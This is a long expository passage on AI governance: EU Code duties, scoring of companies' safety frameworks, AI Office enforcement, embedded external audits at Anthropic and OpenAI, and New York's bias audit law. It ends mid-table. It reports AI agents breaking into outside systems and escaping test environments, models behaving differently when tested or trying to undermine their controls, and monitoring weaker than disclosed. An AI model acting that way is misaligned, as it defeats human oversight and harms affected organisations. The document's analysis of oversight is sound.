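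The head of research can sensibly be given ownership of a risk because that person makes the decisions that create it. If only the safety team answers for safety, everyone else in the company is free to ignore it. But the head of research also has the most to gain from a quick release. The Code deals with this conflict of interest through the chief risk officer, who must have no responsibility for research or products. Small companies can use a simpler arrangement, in which a single board member may do most of the oversight.

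The Commission's report traces these measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries. The closest familiar model is the "three lines of defence", common in banking. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) adapts it for AI developers. The research team is the first line and reports to the chief executive. Risk managers, legal staff and security staff form the second line and report to the board or its risk committee. Internal auditors are the third line and report to the board or its audit committee.

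A bank's risk officer can estimate losses from decades of loan records, and aviation improved its rules by learning from crashes. Nobody has comparable records for AI models that help build a weapon or escape human control. An AI company can therefore use the banking model to decide who should check whom, but not to decide how much risk to accept.

Measure 8.2 requires the company's management to oversee the resources of everyone who holds one of the four responsibilities. It lists staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. A risk officer needs computing power to test a large model for dangerous abilities instead of relying on other people's results, but the research team would like to use the same processors for training. The resource requirement applies Porter and colleagues' proposed test of a fair duty to an executive instead of a nurse. The Code requires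 "appropriate" resources and gives no minimum, but an auditor could still compare what the risk team requested with what it received.

Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy risk culture. Its examples include surveying staff anonymously on whether they feel able to raise concerns, and not retaliating against employees who report risks to the authorities.

Commitment 8 fills a gap in the Alan Turing Institute's idea of answerability because it covers the board as well as the project team. However, it applies only within one company. The developer behind the triage tool could follow all of it without anyone there being responsible for how the tool ranks older women, since the safety chapter covers large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Outsiders may not learn who holds which responsibility. The AI Office gets the full framework within five business days of its approval, but the public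 gets only a summary without sensitive commercial details, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

### From a clause to evidence

A clause can be checked once someone can state what record would show a breach. Measure 7.6 of the Code is a good example because dates would show a breach. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, it must complete a new risk assessment and update the Model Report before releasing the change. Giving the model new tools can be such a change.

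Suppose a developer wants to let its model control a web browser. The table shows one way it could produce evidence that it has followed the clause. The Code requires the changelog, with its version number and date, but the developer would have to choose the rest of the evidence.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Clause | Update the Model Report before releasing a material change |
| Testable claim | For every material change this year, the approval date of the updated report is earlier than the release date |
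| Named owner | The head of product, who may not start the release without the approved report |
| Record | The report's changelog, the signed approval, and an automatic release log with the hash of each version |
| Reviewer | Internal audit, which compares the two sets of dates every quarter; the AI Office on request |
| Action if the test fails | Withdraw browser access, complete the assessment, and record the breach and its cause in the next review of the framework |

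The release log should come from the computers that deliver the model, because the product team could omit a release from a list it typed up itself. The Code already requires the company to review its framework at least once a year and to include in that review any instances in which it did not follow the framework, with the reasons.

The word "material" is the weak point. If the head of product decides that browser access changes little, no update is due and the dates will never show a breach. The company can largely fix this by logging every change, including those it considers minor, with a reason and the name of the person who decided. An auditor can then pick twenty "minor" changes and test whether any of them gave the model new abilities.

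The dates also can't show whether the assessment was any good. A company could copy last year's text, approve it on Monday and release the change on Tuesday. Judging the quality takes an expert who can read the test results and preferably repeat some of the tests.

### Promises too vague to break

Companies' own frameworks are often harder to check. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

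This promise has a clause, an owner, a record and a reviewer, but no test for whether it has been kept. A release with no safeguards would clearly break it. If there are some safeguards, an outsider cannot tell whether they minimise the risk sufficiently, because the framework sets no number or procedure for deciding this. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so the standard partly depends on what competitors do.

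The vagueness is understandable, because nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. A precise figure might only be a guess. A company can instead promise to follow a procedure. For example, it could promise to give outside specialists 500 hours to try to get past the safeguards, and to delay the release if they obtain a usable answer to any of 50 dangerous questions. Passing this test wouldn't prove that the risk was small, but anyone who saw the results could tell whether the company had kept its promise.

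In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies for the non-profit SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company on each criterion, they published a score, the passages it rested on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

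Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The table shows the median in each of the four areas, and the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
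| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The imaginary company would score 54% overall, three times the median. This matches the simple average of the four numbers in the last column, (47 + 39 + 54 + 75) / 4 = 53.75, which is consistent with the four areas having equal weight. Every practice in the calculation is already in use at one of the twelve companies, so the practices can hardly all be impractical.

The gap is widest in governance, the subject of Commitment 8. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic, Cohere and Microsoft have signed the Code, so their full frameworks may describe roles that the public versions leave out.

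Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. They also found that it is unclear who has the final say. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Some had also weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. The Code requires a changelog for each new version of a framework, which would help expose such weakening, at least to the AI Office.

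The scores have limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They measure what a company has promised in writing, so a careful company with a short document may score lower than a careless one with a long document. Scores depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is, and two scorers might reasonably disagree. The benchmark comes from industries that have had decades to develop their rules, so low scores are to be expected in a young field. A score of 34% therefore doesn't show how safe Anthropic's models are, but it does suggest that an outsider could hold the company to only a modest part of what an airline or a nuclear plant would be expected to promise.

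### Three other kinds of code

The EU Code is one of several sets of rules that a developer can follow at the same time. They differ most in what someone outside the company can verify.

In October 2023, the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima Process code. It lists eleven actions, including testing models before release and sharing information about incidents. Since 2025, companies have been able to report on these actions by answering an OECD questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. Because all the companies answer the same questions, readers can compare them and notice when one avoids a question. But the OECD does not audit the answers, so readers learn only what each company claims to do.

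The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's *management system* for AI, meaning the policies, roles and reviews it uses to control its work. A company hires a certification body, whose auditors examine records, interview staff and return for regular checks. This means someone outside the company has seen evidence, which doesn't happen under the Hiroshima process. But the company pays the auditors, and the public usually sees a certificate instead of the audit report. The certificate covers the procedures in a stated part of the organisation. A vendor could hold one for the department that built the triage tool even if the tool ranked older women badly, as long as it had a process for finding and correcting such errors.

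California's SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Courts can therefore enforce a company's own policy, which the company could otherwise ignore. As Stelling and colleagues note, the fine can reach $1 million per violation, but it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. Anyone can compare the framework with what the company visibly does, but only the state's attorney general can seek the fine.

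SB 53 also gives companies a reason to be vague. A company that promises 500 hours of outside testing breaks the law if it stops at 400, while one that promises "appropriate" testing probably doesn't. The EU Code partly counteracts this by specifying what a framework must contain, such as measurable risk levels. One document can serve for both the Code and SB 53, as METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote it for an imaginary developer and based it mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53.

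| Code | Who checks | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | The AI Office | Who signed, and what the published summaries contain |
| Hiroshima Process code | Nobody | Which questions a company answered, and how |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body that the company pays | That a certificate exists, and which activities it covers |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Whether a company's visible conduct matches its published framework |

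None of the four lets the public see the evidence behind a claim, but under the EU Code a public authority can.

### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from model providers, test their models and order providers to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, the maximum fine for large companies is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

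Before August, the AI Office relied on technical discussions with providers. The European Commission still calls these discussions the first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where they aren't enough. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after those powers took effect. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

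Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed this first use of the powers without naming the companies. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Among other things, the Commission asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, according to Nemko Digital, a company that sells compliance services. The Commission also asked what access companies give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

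OpenAI and Anthropic came under particular scrutiny because AI agents built on their models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during the summer. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and security. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) says that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that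 month.

Any investigation will have to deal with a dispute over whether the Act covers the agents' escape from test environments. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this question, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also reports that lawyers disagree. The Code is clearer on this point than the public debate suggests. Its signatories, who include both companies, recognise that they should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before it reaches the market. But a voluntary code can't extend the law. If a court decided that the Act doesn't apply to internal tests, the companies would have broken a promise, but the Commission could not fine them for it.

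The Commission has also opened ways for others to report problems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes one tool for complaints about AI systems under the AI Office's supervision and another for whistleblowers. Its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that companies that build on someone else's model have a separate channel under Article 89(2), which they can use if they believe the model's provider has breached Articles 53 to 55.

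The triage vendor could use this channel if the developer refused to supply the documentation it owes. The channel would help less if the vendor found that the model itself ranked older women too low, because a poor result in one hospital does not by itself breach those articles.

### The paperwork objection

Critics who think the Code suits the companies it is meant to control can quote the Commission. When the final version appeared, Virkkunen called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Companies also write most of the documents that the AI Office reads. The Future Society, two other organisations and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell object, in an open letter summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able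 to verify such claims itself, for example on computing power and test results.

Early experience with a simpler duty, which requires every provider to publish a summary of its training data, supports them. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that leading commercial developers' disclosures remained vague, even though Hugging Face had shown with its summaries that more detail was possible.

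The Commission replies that it can now go beyond the documents. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists in September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could even recall a model, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Code also makes it harder to submit empty reports. Each Model Report must include at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test of what the model was asked and how it answered, and the AI Office can ask for more. Signatories generally have to let independent evaluators test their most capable models, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The Commission can also fine a provider solely for giving the AI Office false or misleading information in reply to a formal request.

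Involving the companies in the drafting was probably unavoidable. Only they knew how their tests worked, and a code written without them might have required things that nobody could do. The shortage of people to check the results is a bigger problem. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. That is little more than one person for each company that received a request in August, and those staff have other work too. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the safety unit alone. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

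The objection is therefore stronger against the checking than against the Code. A dated claim with a named owner helps an investigator after an accident but does little to prevent one. The requests described so far are mostly for companies' explanations of their own practices. To catch a company whose explanation is wrong, the AI Office would have to run some of the tests itself or find someone independent to run them.

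## Outside audits of the leading AI developers

The AI Office has too few people to run many tests itself, and in 2026 some developers began to give other outsiders access. In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving company laptops and office space to staff from METR, the non-profit that wrote the example framework based on the EU Code. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. People often use "testing", "evaluation" and "auditing" interchangeably for this work, but the difference matters because a model can do well in every test while its developer ignores its own safety policy.

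### Testing a model and auditing a company

An audit of an AI company can include testing how its models respond to tasks, but it also examines the company's records, security and decisions, and its claims about them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a combination of *verification* and *evaluation*. Verification is checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation is measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Under the paper's definition, an audit also requires access to information that is not public.

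Brundage and colleagues cite government institutes in Britain and the United States that tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model comes late. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. A model may also recognise that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and behave differently.

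Apollo Research adds that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem behind the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it earns its income from evaluations and wants more access. The point about procedures still holds, because testing a model cannot show whether anyone at the company reads the alarms.

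METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that was an early attempt to look beyond single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR assessed the risks from AI agents the companies used internally, many of which customers would never see.

### Audits by the company's own staff

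In 2020, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, had proposed a procedure for auditing AI from the inside. Their paper, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, drew on practice in aerospace, medical devices and finance. It set out five stages for a company's internal auditors to complete before a product's launch:

1. **Scoping:** compare the intended use with the company's stated principles and consider who might be harmed.
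2. **Mapping:** find out who is building the product and who has a stake in it, and interview the team.
3. **Collecting artifacts:** gather the documents from development, including datasheets and model cards.
4. **Testing:** try the system on difficult cases and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection:** weigh the results against the principles and agree on a plan to reduce the risks.

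In the triage case, the vendor's own auditors might have noticed at the third stage that they had no document explaining how the contractor labelled "urgent" cases, and they could have asked for one while the labels were still easy to change. An outside auditor who arrives after the launch can't catch the gap that early.

The main weakness of internal audits, as Raji and colleagues acknowledged, is that the auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit. Their managers may want the product on sale, and the company need not show the findings to outsiders. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on developers' safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model early to meet a release date. They also mention *groupthink*, the tendency of close-knit teams to keep doubts to themselves. An honest internal audit is still useful to the board, and the EU Code gives internal auditors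 that role. But outsiders have little reason to believe the result, because the company has assessed itself.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose independent audits for companies that develop *frontier AI*, which they define as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available. Auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. For each, they would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

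The audit covers the whole organisation, including its software, its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues want to avoid what they call *abstraction errors*, in which someone judges the whole after examining one part. For example, a filter may block every dangerous question put to the public chatbot while the company's own researchers use a copy without it.

Since some audits go much deeper than others, the paper sorts them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

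| Level | What the auditors do | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of what the company tells them |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information and assess risks across the company | Less of what the company tells them |
| AAL-3 | Check more claims directly, across all relevant systems and processes | That the company is not deliberately deceiving them |
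| AAL-4 | Gather enough evidence to rule out significant deception | Only points too small to change the conclusion |

In January 2026, AAL-1 was the best existing practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

Audits at the higher levels need deeper access. Auditors may have to interview staff, examine the inside of a model, and see how the company trained the model, how the company allocates computing power and what its committees decided. Companies worry about leaks, so the most sensitive material might go only to a few auditors, who would read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise documents that the company will not show to outsiders.

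Each finding would state the assumptions behind it and lapse when an important one stopped being true. If auditors test a model in March and the developer replaces it in April, the March result no longer supports a claim about the model customers are using. The auditors could still reuse some of their earlier work, because a company's management changes more slowly than its software. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic thorough reviews of governance, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of anything that changes from day to day.

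The paper described AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible. One difficulty is that signed records can't reveal what a developer has left out of them. To rule out deception, an auditor would need to verify that the company had disclosed every relevant training run and every running copy of its models, without relying only on logs the company controls. Auditors would also need expertise in AI, security and corporate governance, which few organisations combine, so the paper suggests they work in consortia.

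### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models between February and July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that summarises the changes, the company raised its rating for the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". *Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for misuse.

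Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the misalignment rating with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning abilities they could use without anyone noticing. Others are that the known misalignment would do little harm and that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment across many situations. Anthropic bases that last claim partly on experience with earlier models and on tests of the current ones. It then argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model did misbehave. The report also includes a short review in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, assesses the argument.

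In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after comments from the company but kept all its conclusions.

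METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of a catastrophe was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the training meant to give the models the right aims. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that an assessment of this kind would detect a higher risk.

After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have understood the argument and still overestimated the monitoring.

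The reason for the verdict also limits how long it can last. If a model is safe mostly because it can't do much harm, each more capable model weakens the case for safety. A verdict based on good safeguards would hold up much better after a new release, as long as the company kept the safeguards in place. Under the expiry rule that Brundage and colleagues propose, METR's opinion should lapse as soon as Anthropic uses a substantially more capable model.

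This review tested Anthropic's reasoning more than its facts. If the company had left an incident out of its internal report, METR could hardly have discovered it from that report. The review ranked close to the bottom of the assurance scale, but it was still useful because METR publicly disagreed with the company about how good the evidence was.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker model posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the company's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. It said it expected Anthropic to revise the public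 report. The miscounted answer was a small error, but only someone with access to the underlying material was likely to find it.

### More access, less published evidence

METR's next assessment went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. They interviewed company staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

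METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. An index that combines benchmark results gave a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The same calculation with models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

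METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help competitors move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders can therefore see where evidence is missing but can't check the reasoning behind the estimate.

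*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differed in wording. In the public version, the company reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, though it wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

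An auditor checking only whether the public sentence was true would have passed it, since 1.97 is less than two. Auditors therefore also have to judge whether a true statement gives readers the right impression. METR did this in a companion piece, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models available in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

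### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

The October review and the November assessment both took place under older or special terms. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review, and it could redact any non-public information from the assessment. The arrangement described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives METR stronger rights, at least on paper.

According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers get roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto their reports and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and model design details. METR may say publicly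 whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI chose narrower projects. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with an agreed scope. The protocols cover a secure on-site workplace, conversations with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a way to settle disputes.

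| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Set separately for each project |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | Particular questions about alignment, safeguards or monitoring |
| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI may request a delay |
| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information |

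Two of the projects have specific scopes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people on whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. The team will study whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests to see how well they capture deception and similar behaviour.

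Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the pilot falls short of that pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than what Altman promised.

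A narrow project can answer its question well, perhaps better than a team with a vague brief to look at everything. But a reviewer of OpenAI's alignment tests who hears about a security failure, for example, may have no right to pursue it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust their scope as problems emerge. Apollo Research did obtain the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it could not examine.

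Anthropic's terms are better for accountability because METR can follow a problem from one team to another, but how much better depends on the redactions. Details of model design are a broad category at an AI company, and the November assessment showed how much evidence can be redacted for commercial reasons even when the evaluators have seen all of it.

### How far the comparison with accountancy goes

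Brundage and colleagues use financial auditing as one of their models. Investors can't inspect a company's books themselves, so they rely on an accountant to check them against published standards. They have reason to trust the accountant's opinion because rules protect the accountant's independence and another body oversees auditors. In the United States, that body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of Enron. It inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can penalise them.

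Brundage and colleagues propose that a similar body supervise AI auditors. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving from an auditor to a developer, or the reverse. Some of the paper's nearly 50 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce. The proposals benefit from their experience, but as future auditors they should not have the final say on the rules.

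No such body exists yet, and Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture shows why one would be useful. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to test its models and safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither was available.

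Companies also pay the accountants who audit them, so payment alone does not disqualify Accenture. But the rules for auditors of listed companies restrict other business ties with the client, and this tie is large. A firm that has built much of its own work on Claude would lose money if it reported that Claude was unsafe, though it would also have a good reason to want to know whether Claude was safe.

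METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest because it is funded by donations and takes no payment from Anthropic, only free use of the models. Gyges (2026) still argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not one. METR shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and by its own account some of its people have strong social ties to employees of those companies. Gyges argues that many of these METR staff would have to withdraw under the rules for accountants. He also considers METR too small and objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

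The most serious criticism concerns METR's authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. A bank can't turn its examiners away, because their powers come from the law. METR has no such powers, and it needs Anthropic's cooperation for its next assessment as well as this one. METR does have the advantage that it can publish its findings, while those of bank examiners usually stay confidential. In Bovens's terms, METR can question the company and pass judgement, but the consequences have to come from customers, investors, courts or regulators, so METR can give a regulator useful evidence but can't adequately replace one.

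Some parts of accountancy are harder for AI auditors to copy. An accountant checks last year's accounts, which no longer change, has detailed rules for matters such as when a sale counts as income, and can write to the bank to confirm a balance. An AI auditor studies systems that may change during the audit, and nearly all the evidence is inside the company. A cloud provider could perhaps confirm how much computing power a training run used, but nobody outside the company could confirm that staff took a warning seriously.

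A deeper problem is the lack of settled criteria. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about verifying and auditing before there is much to audit against. Companies rarely make standard claims about risk that someone could clearly prove or disprove. There is no accepted way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment benchmark only because training taught it to pass that benchmark.

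Cotra concludes that the evidence must be public, because nobody can develop safety standards from judgements they can't inspect. Brundage and colleagues reply in effect that publication isn't enough, since some details would help criminals or competitors and many need an expert to interpret them. Both are partly right. An auditor can already confirm simple facts in private, such as whether a company ran the tests it reported or whether its monitoring covered all internal use. But a rating of "low" for the risk of catastrophe is still an expert opinion, even after a confidential audit.

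### What happens after the model leaves the developer

Even a perfect audit of the developer would reveal little about the triage tool. Brundage and colleagues deliberately exclude companies that only deploy models or build them into products. They expect an improvement at the developer to benefit every product built on its model, and they argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. They also set aside most questions about models with published weights, so a vendor that had downloaded its model might have no audit to rely on.

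METR's team could spend a year at the developer without learning that a hospital discourages nurses from overruling the tool. It would also have no reason to examine the contractor's labels, because the vendor added those later. A favourable audit could even mislead the hospital if the vendor quoted it in a sales brochure, because METR's reviews of Anthropic concern catastrophes, not mistakes about single patients.

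Brundage and colleagues accept this and call for separate assessments in particular sectors and places of use. The organisation using a tool may be poorly placed to commission such an assessment, because it often knows least about how the tool works. New York City nevertheless required employers to commission bias audits of hiring tools.

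## New York City's bias audit law: a duty placed on employers alone

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision-making software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. It places duties only on the employers and employment agencies that use the tools, not on the companies that build them.

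### What an employer has to do

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques and "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law covers jobs at an office in the city, even part-time, and fully remote jobs attached to such an office. It also covers employment agencies in the city. The law applies to screening as well as final decisions, but not to searching a database of CVs for people to invite, because those people haven't yet applied for a particular job.

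An employer that wants to use such a tool must:

- have an independent auditor examine it for bias, and repeat the audit every year;
- publish a summary with the date, the source of the data, the results for each group and the number of people whose group is unknown;
- tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses.

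The auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, sell or use the tool. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but Wright and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job advertisement or per applicant, so the cost of ignoring the law is unclear.

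Local Law 144 does not require any particular audit result, so an employer can publish very poor results and keep using the tool without violating it. Discrimination law still applies, but DCWP passes discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

A vendor may commission an audit and share it with its customers, but the law doesn't require it to. If the retailer in the EU example were hiring in New York, it would have to make sure that someone had audited the tool, while the software company that sold it would have no duty under this law. Wright and colleagues say the duty falls on employers because the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere, and because American employment law focuses on dealings between employers and workers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court is considering the separate question of whether a vendor can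 be liable under discrimination law.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the *impact ratio*:

*impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group*

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that the tool advances. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of the group that scored above the median of all applicants.

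Under the *four-fifths rule*, which dates from federal guidelines of 1978, US agencies generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Such a ratio is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination, and a higher ratio doesn't rule it out. Local Law 144 doesn't mention the rule, but it requires the figures needed to apply it.

Suppose 800 people apply to the retailer, and 100 of them don't state their sex.

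| Group | Applicants | Advanced by the tool | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
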